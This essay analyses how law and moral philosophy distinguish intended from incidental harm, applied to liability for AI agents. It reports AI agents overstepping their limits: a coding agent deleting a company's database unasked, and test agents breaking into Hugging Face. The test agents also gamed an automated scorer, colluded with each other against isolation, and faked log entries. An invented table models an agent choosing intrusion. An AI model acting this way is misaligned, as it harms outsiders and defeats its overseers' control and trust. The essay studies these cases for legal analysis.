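# Incidental and Intended Harm in Law, and Liability for the Side Effects of AI Agents

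## Intended, known, risked and accidental harm in law

Legal systems treat intended harm differently from harm that people cause while pursuing something else. Someone who burns down a neighbour's barn out of spite commits a serious crime, but if a spark from their bonfire sets it alight, they may owe compensation or nothing, depending on what they knew and how careful they were. Lawyers have several ways to make these distinctions, which they developed for humans.

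AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little supervision, make it harder to decide whether liability should depend on what someone wanted, what they knew, how much care they took, or only on whether the harm happened. A company might give an agent a legitimate goal, and the agent might damage an uninvolved person's property while pursuing it, even though nobody at the company wanted the damage. A court would also have to decide whose wants, knowledge and care should count.

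### The people around an agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal someone has set. This is close to the working definition in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The paper identifies three features that matter for liability: an agent works with little or no human intervention between instruction and outcome, it breaks a goal into smaller tasks and adjusts its plan when a step fails, and it has tools that change things in the world. For example, a chatbot can draft an email cancelling a hotel room for a person to send, but an agent can send the email itself.

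The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, though different companies often build the two. IMDA separates the firm that provides the model from the firms that supply the agent's tools and assemble the finished product, and any of them may have contributed to a failure. The deployer is the person or company that uses the agent for its own purposes, such as a bank automating its back office or someone booking a restaurant table. IMDA classes private individuals separately, as end users. A company that runs an agent it built is both developer and deployer.

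A third party is someone whom the agent harms and who has no contract with its developer or deployer. Developers and deployers can agree in advance who will bear which loss, but a third party cannot rely on those terms, because under the doctrine of privity only the parties to a contract can ordinarily enforce it. The third party also had no say in whether to run the agent. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) illustrates the range of control with a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle and a patient on whom a hospital uses AI without the patient's knowledge. Third parties are in a worse position than even the patient, who at least had dealings with the hospital.

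### Why every rule attaches to a person or a company

An AI agent cannot be a defendant because it lacks legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. People and companies have this capacity. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, concludes that a claimant or prosecutor must therefore find a person or company to hold liable. If an offence requires knowledge, the relevant person must have known, and nothing inside the agent can substitute for that person's knowledge.

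This rules out a kind of claim that victims of human error often make. When a delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car, the driver's employer is usually vicariously liable, which means it has to pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. Vicarious liability requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement of July 2026 on harms that nobody caused deliberately, reaches the same conclusion. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises it as saying that no one is vicariously liable for an AI system as such, though an employer may still be liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. A firm that replaces an error-prone clerk with an equally error-prone agent may therefore avoid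 liability it would have had for the clerk's mistakes, unless a claimant can show that the firm itself was at fault.

Legislators could change this. Legal personality is a creation of law, and the Law Commission points out that a river in New Zealand and temples in India have a form of it. Giving it to some AI systems might fill gaps in which no person or company is liable, and might encourage innovation by separating developers from their products' liabilities. It might also let those developers use the agent to avoid liability they should bear. The practical objection seems to me stronger. An agent owns nothing, so a victim who wins a judgment against it can collect only if somebody has set aside funds. Legislators would still have to decide who must provide those funds and when they are paid out.

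### The ladder of mental states

The clearest list of the mental states a court can look for in a defendant is in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The Code has four kinds of culpability, or blameworthy states of mind, which are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Liability without any fault ranks below them. The Code has no legal force of its own, but *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five American states whose culpability provisions show its influence.

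A demolition firm is hired to bring down an old warehouse a metre from a neighbour's house, and the work cracks the house's side wall, which will cost $40,000 to repair. The firm may have intended the damage, known it would happen, risked it, or caused it by accident.

**Purpose.** A person acts purposely towards a result, or with direct intent, when causing it is their "conscious object". Here, the firm's owner tells the crew to hit the neighbour's house in order to buy the plot cheaply. The owner has no interest in cracked walls for their own sake, but still causes them purposely because they are the means to a cheap purchase.

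**Knowledge.** The owner has nothing against the neighbour, but an engineer has reported that the two buildings share a foundation and that the planned explosive charge will crack the neighbour's house. The owner reads the report and orders the charge anyway because it is the cheapest method. The owner would be relieved if the wall survived, and the plan would still succeed. Under the Code, a person causes a result knowingly when they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. Lawyers also call this oblique intent, although the Code uses "intentionally" only for purpose.

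**Recklessness.** Now the engineer puts the chance of a crack at one in five and recommends bracing the wall, which would take two days. The owner skips the bracing, consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Under the Code, ignoring the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given the owner's purpose and what the owner knew about the circumstances. Because purpose counts, a one-in-five chance of a crack might be acceptable if the warehouse was about to fall on a school.

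**Negligence.** The owner never hires an engineer and does not know that the house is in danger, though any competent demolition firm would have checked. The risk can be as large as in the reckless case, but this owner did not notice it and should have. For criminal liability, the failure to notice must again be a gross deviation, here from the care that a reasonable person would take.

**No fault.** The firm commissions a survey, braces the wall and takes the warehouse down by hand. A cellar not shown on any plan gives way, and the wall cracks through no one's fault. Under a rule that requires fault, the neighbour bears the $40,000 loss. Under strict liability the firm pays regardless, though some forms require proof of a defect, for example in a product. The Code restricts strict liability in criminal law mainly to minor offences, which it calls violations, and to offences in other statutes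 where the legislature plainly meant to dispense with fault.

Proof of a more culpable state of mind satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so where an offence requires recklessness, proof of knowledge or purpose is also enough. If a statute does not specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so carelessness alone is not enough for a conviction unless the legislature has made it enough.

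The Code also applies the ladder to each element of an offence separately. In all five versions, the demolition firm brings down the warehouse on purpose, but its state of mind towards the *house* changes. One act can therefore have a lawful goal and a culpable side effect. A side effect is a result that is neither the goal of a plan nor a means to it, so it can never be on the top rung, and the dispute over the side effects of AI agents is about the other four.

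The levels of fault differ from one another in several respects. Purpose differs from knowledge in what the person is aiming at, and purposeful harm may even be less likely to occur than knowing harm. A poor shot who fires at a distant window acts purposely and will probably miss. Knowledge differs from recklessness mainly in the probability of harm, recklessness differs from negligence in the person's awareness of the risk, and negligence differs from accident in whether the person should have taken more care. A developer could rank high on one of these factors and low on another, for instance by knowing a great deal about an agent's failures and taking every sensible precaution against them.

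### Punishment, compensation and permission

Criminal and civil law use these distinctions differently. Most criminal offences require a particular state of mind, as the Law Commission notes, whereas only some civil claims do. In a criminal case, the state seeks to punish and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the injured person usually seeks compensation and need only show that the claim is more likely true than not.

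"Negligence" means different things in the Code and in tort, the part of civil law that deals with wrongs outside contract. The Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. In tort, an ordinary failure to take reasonable care can be enough, provided that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and the failure caused the loss. The owner who forgot to hire an engineer might well owe the neighbour $40,000 without having committed a crime.

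Civil liability is usually what matters to a third party. According to SCL's summary of the Taskforce's statement, negligence is likely to be the main way to recover a loss in English law where there is no contract, and liability without fault is the exception. It is still unclear how courts will apply these rules to AI agents. Solicitors Journal lists possible standards ranging from strict liability to intentional wrongdoing, and finds no court case that directly addresses the question.

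The choice between them depends partly on what liability is for. IMDA's working group of Singapore lawyers agreed that its aims are accountability, compensation and deterrence, balanced against the wish to leave room for innovation. These aims do not all lead to the same rung. Blame depends heavily on what the owner of the demolition firm was thinking, but compensation hardly does, since the neighbour needs $40,000 for the wall in every version of the story.

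Everything described so far applies after the wall has cracked. A city can also act beforehand by requiring a permit for demolition and attaching conditions to it, such as a survey, bracing or insurance. Liability depends on a victim noticing the harm, tracing it to someone and suing, while a permit depends on an official foreseeing the harm well enough to set sensible terms. Some permits even allow a certain amount of expected harm, such as those issued under United States wildlife law for projects that will incidentally kill protected animals.

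### Two incidents and an invented fleet

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, relays the founder's account that the agent was working on a routine task and deleted the data to fix a credential mismatch, although nobody had asked it to. The outage lasted more than thirty hours, and the founder confirmed the following Monday that the data was back.

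PocketOS was the deployer, and Anthropic and the maker of Cursor were the developers. The rental firms were PocketOS's customers, so they could seek a remedy under their contracts. The third parties were the people who came to collect a car and found, as TechRound reported, that staff could not match them with a booking. Whether the deletion was a side effect depends on whose plan one considers. It was a means of fixing the credentials in the steps the agent followed, but neither a goal nor a means in the plan PocketOS had set.

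The other incident is the intrusion into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology. In July 2026, OpenAI attributed the intrusion to its own models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). A lawsuit against OpenAI followed in September, on the argument that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

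A hypothetical example with invented, round figures illustrates harm that recurs at a low rate better than single incidents do. In the example, a booking fleet of AI agents books travel, restaurants and appointments for its deployers, handling ten million tasks a year. One task in 100,000 damages an outsider, for instance when an agent overloads a small hotel's website by checking it too often, or holds rooms that it never releases. At an average loss of $2,000, that makes 100 incidents and $200,000 of damage a year, or two cents per task. Nobody wants these incidents or can tell in advance which tasks will cause them.

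## Whose intention counts: the agent's or the developer's

When an agent in the booking fleet overloads a hotel's website, the agent is not trying to cause the damage, and its developer does not want it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, however, hundreds of agents worked for days to get into another company's systems, though the company running them did not want this. Whether a court finds that harm intentional will depend on whether it looks at the agents' intentions or the people's.

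An agent can have a plan in the relevant sense without having a mind, and it often writes the plan down as it goes.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, as both developer and deployer, was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, sets tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products to see what the models could do.

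*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, whose team spent six days at OpenAI, found that each agent was instructed to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many of the tasks could not be solved that way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and nearly all the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

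The agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, some internal data and four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* described the damage disclosed by then as limited, and Hugging Face had found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The harm was mainly a loss of confidentiality, along with the work of investigating the breach and securing the systems again.

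OpenAI first said that the models broke in because they wanted the test's solutions (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). METR later found that the agents already had a way to produce the flags, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

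No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, though the agents did give each other orders. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because, according to its written reasoning, the user had asked for a test target and "not external HF". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. The message was not legal authorisation, because neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had given the sender authority to permit the access.

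The lawsuit that followed may never settle what OpenAI owes Hugging Face, which is not a party to it. The plaintiff is a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and seeks a court order but no damages. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

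According to Lotz, the complaint alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one suspects. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* emphasises what the company knew. Since an agent cannot be a defendant, the allegation about employees and officers probably matters more. The complaint also cites a California statute, AB 316, that stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. The plaintiff would still have to prove a state of mind where the law requires one.

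### Two plans for one event

OpenAI planned to measure its models' abilities by running agents on difficult tasks with some safeguards off. The intrusion was not part of that plan, and cheating makes a test less informative. The agents' plan was to pass the tasks by fooling the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked, so the intrusion was a means in their plan.

This distinction explains why two experts described the event in opposite ways. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the result "clearly unintended" and said that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Woodward was talking about the agent's goal, and Hobbhahn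 about what OpenAI had wanted.

The same split appears in more formal documents. OpenAI's technical report calls the models' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the tests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's analysis, *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), calls them "merely instrumental steps" towards the models' objective. Both are correct, because the intrusion was a byproduct with respect to OpenAI's plan but an instrumental step in the agents' plan. Calling the intrusion a side effect is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whose plan is meant.

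For many harms, it makes no difference whether a court examines the agent's plan or the deployer's. The overloaded hotel website, for example, is a side effect in both. The two plans differ when an agent chooses a harmful *means* to a legitimate goal, as the coding agent at PocketOS did.

### Telling a means from a side effect

A simple test of whether a harm is intended is to ask whether the plan would fail without it. A dentist's patient expects pain, but the treatment would work just as well without it, so the pain is a side effect. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) contrasts this with an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt a public official. His goal may have been admirable, but his plan could not work unless the mayor took the bribe.

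The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a fuller account in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), based on what an intention does in a person's thinking. Someone who intends a result works out how to achieve it, rejects other plans that would get in its way, and keeps adjusting what they do until the result comes about. People do none of this for a side effect they merely expect. For example, a dentist who expects a treatment to hurt does not look for another way to cause pain if the patient feels none.

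By this standard, the agents intended to get into Hugging Face. METR describes them working through obstacles to access, and hundreds of them dropping other projects once one agent found a promising route. One agent asked the others to wait while it prepared its next step, and they reasoned about whether to do so. Bratman's account predicts this kind of coordination. Nobody at OpenAI did anything comparable, and when staff worked out what was happening, they tried to stop it.

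The test works only if we specify the result precisely. The agents needed access to Hugging Face's systems, so the access was a means in their plan. They did not need Hugging Face to spend money on an investigation, so that expense was a side effect. A law against unauthorised access addresses the means, while a claim for the cost of cleaning up addresses the side effect. Lawyers therefore have some freedom to make a harm look more or less intentional by describing it broadly or narrowly.

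The same goes for the booking fleet. Suppose an agent holds six rooms at a small hotel while its user decides between them. Holding the rooms is a means, because the user would otherwise risk losing them. The hotel's lost sales are a side effect, because the plan would succeed even if the hotel were half empty that night and lost no sales. The principle of double effect addresses the separate question of whether causing harm as a means is morally worse than causing it as a side effect.

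### Two definitions on one decision table

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner turned a version of this test into a calculation in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Their definition requires a list of the actions open to an agent, the probabilities the agent assigns to each action's possible outcomes, and a number for how good each outcome is by the agent's own standards.

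The calculation starts with the action the agent chose. Pick some feature of the outcome, and suppose that this feature would turn out exactly as it does under the chosen action *whatever the agent did*. If another action would now be at least as good, the agent had been acting in order to affect that feature. If the chosen action is still strictly the best, the feature was not the reason for it. In symbols, where a is the chosen action and EU is expected utility, the agent acts in order to affect X when

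EU(a′, with X fixed as it would be under a) ≥ EU(a)

for at least one alternative action a′. The full definition lets X be a group of features, and it requires the group to be as small as possible, so that irrelevant features cannot get in alongside relevant ones. To intend a particular value of X, such as getting access, the agent must also consider that value possible and at least as good as the other possible values.

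In an invented example, an agent is stuck on a test task. It values a pass at 100 points, subtracts points for effort, and gives no weight to anyone else's losses.

| Action | Chance of passing | Effort | Expected score | Access to an outsider's files | Outsider's clean-up bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the task as impossible | 0% | 0 | 0 | No | $0 |
| Keep to the permitted method | 5% | 2 | 3 | No | $0 |
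| Break into the outsider's files | 40% | 10 | 30 | Yes | $50,000 |

The agent breaks in because that option has the highest score, 30. To test whether it intended the access, we can ask what it would do if the files were open to it anyway. The permitted method would then have a 40% chance of success for an effort of 2, which gives a score of 38. Breaking in would no longer be the best choice, so the agent intended the access.

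Suppose instead that the outsider will face the $50,000 bill whatever the agent does. The scores stay at 0, 3 and 30, and the agent still breaks in. The bill played no part in the agent's choice, so it is a side effect.

The developer faces a different decision, which is whether to monitor a test closely. Suppose the test is worth 100 to the developer without close monitoring and 80 with it, because monitoring is expensive. An intrusion would cost the developer 500, and the chance of one is 1% without monitoring and 0.01% with it. The expected value is 95 without monitoring and just under 80 with it, so the developer skips the monitoring. It would make the same choice if the chance of an intrusion were 1% either way, since the values would then be 95 and 75. The developer therefore did not intend the intrusion, although it accepted the risk of one. The definition correctly gives different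 answers for the agent and the developer about the same event.

Ashton instead bases a definition of direct intent on legal sources. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The result does not have to be likely. The agent also directly intends any result it must bring about to reach its goal. The agent in the table intends to get access under this definition too.

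The definitions give different results for the bill. Ashton's definition treats a result as an "implicit" aim whenever the agent had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause that result. The agent in the table had two such alternatives, so if it foresaw the bill at all, it directly intended the bill under that definition.

Ashton defends this as a description of what courts already do. Someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny meaning to harm them. Taken literally, though, the rule covers too much and leaves little difference between purpose and recklessness. Drivers know that driving to work is more likely to cause a crash than staying at home, so every driver who crashed would have intended the crash. The developer would also have intended an intrusion that costs it 500, because it knew that monitoring would make one less likely.

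Ashton's idea works better as a rule of evidence. If someone passes over a safer option that would have served them just as well, that is a reason to suspect they wanted the harm. The agent's safer options scored 0 and 3, while the one it chose scored 30, so the higher score is an obvious explanation for its choice that does not involve wanting the outsider to pay $50,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version seems closer to the Model Penal Code's "conscious object", but it is hard to apply because it requires a table of probabilities and values, which nobody has for an agent built on a large language model.

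### Attributing an intention to a person

Even with a perfect definition of intent, a court could only establish what the agent intended, and it needs a person or a company to hold liable. The most conservative approach is to treat the agent as a tool, so that someone who uses software to commit a crime is as guilty as someone who uses a crowbar. Ashton notes that the law goes further in the doctrine of innocent agency, under which a person who gets an unwitting human to commit a crime is also guilty. If the agent's owner did not intend a crime, the court asks whether the owner was reckless or careless.

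The tool view keeps attention on people, but it leaves a gap when a system learns to do something criminal that nobody asked for. Accessory liability does not close the gap, because helping or encouraging a crime is normally an offence only if someone else commits it, and an agent cannot commit a crime. If 700 human contractors had spent those days breaking into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had each person's intentions to consider, but because 700 agents did it, nobody intended the break-in under the tool view. The gap is smaller than it sounds, since OpenAI could still be liable for recklessness or negligence.

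Courts have some experience with software that acts unsupervised. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that two companies' programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine ran the exchange, and a fault had stopped its software from receiving other prices. B2C2's program had a fallback price, very favourable to B2C2, which its programmer had set months earlier for use when there was no market data. Quoine's software treated the fallback price as the market price and closed several other traders' positions in trades with B2C2. Quoine then cancelled the trades. It argued that the contracts were void because those traders had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known that.

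A program has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine. As Ashton explains, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the programs, because they were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The judges asked whether the programmer had known that anyone accepting the fallback price would be making a mistake, and had designed the program to profit from it. Quoine could not show this, so its argument failed.

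That reasoning is hard to extend to AI agents. B2C2's programmer had at least chosen the price, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or wrote an instruction that led predictably to it, so a court looking for the programmer's intention would find none.

Lord Mance, who dissented, wrote that the law "must be adapted" to algorithms and artificial intelligence. His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of these trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Anyone who had read the agents' messages on 11 July would likewise have realised that the agents were attacking another company, but nobody at OpenAI was reading the messages. Lord Mance's test made sense for deciding whether to reverse a trade, because B2C2 would only have lost a windfall. If it were used to assign blame, it would treat a company as knowing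 something because an imaginary observer would have known it, which is close to a negligence standard.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think it is a mistake to search for a mind. They regard intent as a legal tool for deciding which agreements bind people, allocating blame and identifying conduct that calls for stricter duties. In one of their examples, a man claimed he had agreed to sell his farm as a joke. A court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing employees' mental states to them. Gervais and Nay would treat an agent's conduct as intentional where that serves the purpose of a particular legal rule, and attribute it to the people or companies behind the agent. The agent would not need to become a legal person.

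This approach is attractive in contract law. A company that sets up an agent to make purchases has chosen to be bound by what it buys, and sellers rely on that choice. The approach is less convincing for harm to third parties. When courts attribute an employee's intention to a company, a human being had that intention, whereas here the law would have to treat an agent's plan as the developer's. The developer might have forbidden that plan, as OpenAI did when it told its agents to use only one method. Blaming OpenAI for *intending* the intrusion would misdescribe what it did wrong. Gervais and Nay also rely on doctrines such as employer liability, which, in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view, does not apply to an AI system as such under English law.

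A more modest proposal is to use the agent's behaviour as evidence about its developer or owner. Ashton suggests that an owner would find it harder to deny knowing what an algorithm was doing if there were a clear way to show that the algorithm intended it. In a relevant experiment, Gervais and Nay gave an agent the job of building a small server program, then sabotaged the work with missing components, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. In fifty trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and hardly ever just repeated a failed command. Courts often infer a person's purpose from that kind of persistence.

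The experiment tested one assigned goal in a fairly simple setting. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents' goals did shift. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting whatever might help the group, and one wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". In a later evaluation, OpenAI also found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. An agent's persistence is therefore evidence about a particular configuration, and a court may learn more from the developer's choice of configuration than from the persistence.

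An agent's purpose is evidence of what people knew only if those people could see it. OpenAI had systems that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is good evidence of what OpenAI could have found out, but little evidence of what it intended or knew on 11 July.

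For harm to third parties, it seems best to reserve "intended" for what people aimed at, and to use the agent's plan as evidence of what those people knew or should have known. The tool view is right about who can have a guilty mind, but a court would be wrong to ignore the agent's plan on that basis, because the plan is often the best record of how the harm came about.

### Proving what an agent or a developer had in mind

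Juries have always had to infer intentions. The trial judge in an English murder case, *R v Moloney*, told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside. Ashton expected algorithms to be easier, since an expert can examine one and check what probability it assigned to a result. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion even left written reasoning. One of them wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" about the attack and then "Yet goal solution", which would be close to a confession if a human defendant had written it.

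However, a model produces its written reasoning along with its actions, and that reasoning may not reflect what caused them. OpenAI quotes several agents that recognised the problem. Some refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Others expressed similar doubts and went ahead. The doubts show that the agents had the relevant information, but not how much it influenced their actions.

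Records can also be false. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked entries, in which the agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes it found were small, easily spotted trials, and the reasoning around them was about fooling the automated scorer and did not mention deceiving people. METR could not rule out subtler fakes.

Proving an agent's intention can also be expensive. METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents to read most of them. The reviewing agents made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, a reviewing agent failed to make clear that another agent's conduct was plainly malicious. The investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits provided by OpenAI, which also set its scope and could redact confidential material. A hotel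 that has lost $2,000 to a booking agent could not pay for such an inquiry, so its claim would not be worth bringing if it depended on proving what the agent was trying to do.

The developer's knowledge is easier to investigate, because companies keep ordinary records of warnings and decisions. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The company found a serious compromise of its own systems on 5 July, made repairs, and resumed the tests on 7 July. These events are evidence of what various people at OpenAI knew, though they don't suggest that anyone wanted an attack on Hugging Face.

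It is less clear what OpenAI knew as a company. According to the report, the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the agents' message board or did not see its significance. Gervais and Nay point out that courts sometimes combine what different employees knew. A court that did so here could find that OpenAI knew by 7 July that its agents were coordinating and getting around its restrictions. If the court considered each person separately, it might find that those who restarted the tests did not know this.

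## Double effect: when causing a foreseen harm can be permitted

The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, holds that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The distinction between means and side effects therefore matters to whether causing a harm was acceptable, but does not settle it alone.

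### From self-defence to four conditions

Philosophers usually trace the principle to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Augustine had held that private people may not kill even to save their own lives. Aquinas replied that an act of self-defence can have two effects, saving the defender and killing the attacker, and that the defender need intend only the first. He added that a defender who uses more force than necessary acts unlawfully.

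Later theologians turned this argument into a general test. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may cause a foreseen harm only if four conditions hold:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the harm.
3. The harm is not the means of producing the good effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

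The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who foresee harming others must also try to reduce the harm, not just regret it, and must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to do so.

The principle does not excuse every unintended harm, though people often think it does. A doctor who gave a patient a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stone pain might intend only to relieve the pain, but that relief could not justify the patient's death.

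Traditional Catholic teaching never permits killing an innocent person as a means to an end. A secular version of double effect holds only that harm used as a means needs a stronger justification than the same harm caused as a side effect. The secular version suits AI agents better, because most of the harm they do to outsiders is loss of money, data or time, and few people think it is always wrong to cause such losses deliberately.

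### The two bombers

The standard example compares two wartime pilots. A tactical bomber attacks a weapons factory, knowing that the bombs will also kill people who live nearby. A terror bomber attacks the same site in order to kill those people and frighten the enemy into surrender. Suppose the same number of people die in both attacks.

In *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, Gould applies the conditions to both the tactical bomber and the terror bomber. Attacking a military target is acceptable in itself under the laws of war. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the factory and would succeed just as well if the neighbourhood were empty, so the deaths are not a means. The remaining question is whether destroying the factory justifies the deaths. That question doesn't arise for the terror bomber, whose plan is already ruled out because it works by killing civilians.

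Changing the example slightly shows how the other conditions apply. If the factory makes only boots and a thousand people live beside it, the tactical bomber still does not aim at them, but the harm to them is out of proportion to the military gain. Using poison gas would be wrong in itself, whatever the target. If the streets are empty at night, Walzer's requirement is a reason to attack then, even if doing so is more dangerous for the pilot.

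### How finely can an intention be described?

Gould recounts the defence of a more sophisticated terror bomber, imagined by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. This pilot claims not to intend anyone's death, because the plan requires only that the civilians *seem* dead until the war ends, and the pilot would be delighted if they came back to life afterwards. Accepting this defence would mean that hardly anyone ever intends to kill.

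Some results seem so close to what a person is aiming at that the person must intend them too, but it is hard to say how close a result must be. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The legal philosopher Antony Duff argued that nobody can intend to cut a living person into small pieces without intending that person's death. His argument is convincing in extreme cases but does not provide a general rule, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged.

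A precise theory of intention may even help the sophisticated bomber. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) sets out a formal logic in which people can intend one thing without intending another that they know is equivalent. That seems right as psychology, but it lets people describe their intentions very narrowly.

Warren Quinn avoided the problem by asking instead whether the plan makes use of the victims. In what he called direct agency, a person deliberately involves others in something because involving them is useful, and they are harmed as a result. The sophisticated bomber needs the civilians to be bombed, so his act is direct agency even if he hopes they will revive. The tactical bomber has no use for them. Quinn thought direct agency could be permissible, but that it needs a greater benefit to justify it than harm that doesn't involve using the victims does.

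Quinn's version covers some acts that seem blameless, such as a surgeon performing a dangerous operation, which deliberately involves the patient and may harm them. The obvious explanation for why the operation is acceptable is that the patient agrees to it and stands to gain. Third parties harmed by an AI agent usually have not agreed to its actions and do not stand to gain from them.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have used a version of the sophisticated bomber's defence. They needed to read certain files, and it made no difference to them whether Hugging Face lost its confidentiality. The defence fails under Quinn's version of double effect, because the agents' plan used Hugging Face's systems and that use caused the harm.

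Moral disapproval may also influence decisions about what someone intended. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a worker to spare a rare wildflower. Many people would say that this person meant to kill the worker, but would not say so of someone who diverts the trolley to save five lives. Yet in both cases, the worker's death does nothing to help achieve the goal. Jurors who reason this way would be calling a harm intended because they already thought it wrong. The test from the previous section, which depends on what an agent would have done if it could have had the result anyway, is less open to this bias.

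### Does intention affect what is permissible?

Some philosophers accept the distinction between intended and foreseen harm but deny that it can make an act right or wrong. In her 1991 article *Self-Defense*, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a weapons factory next to a children's hospital. She argued that it would be absurd to reply that it depends on his intentions. In her view, he needs to think about the factory, the children and the war, and examining his own motives will not help.

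T. M. Scanlon developed the point, arguing that an intention can show that a person reasoned badly, and so count against their character, but does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Gould quotes his complaint that nobody had given "a satisfying theoretical explanation" of why the distinction between intended and foreseen harm should matter morally.

One reply is that an intention governs what a person does next. Alison Hills, another philosopher Gould discusses, points out that people who intend a result choose their actions to bring it about and check whether they are succeeding. If the civilians leave town overnight, the tactical bomber is relieved and the terror bomber looks for them elsewhere. Thomson's pilot asked about dropping one load of bombs, but the tactical bomber and the terror bomber have plans that would lead them to act differently in other circumstances.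 Scanlon could accept this and still say that intention helps to predict wrongful acts but doesn't make them wrong.

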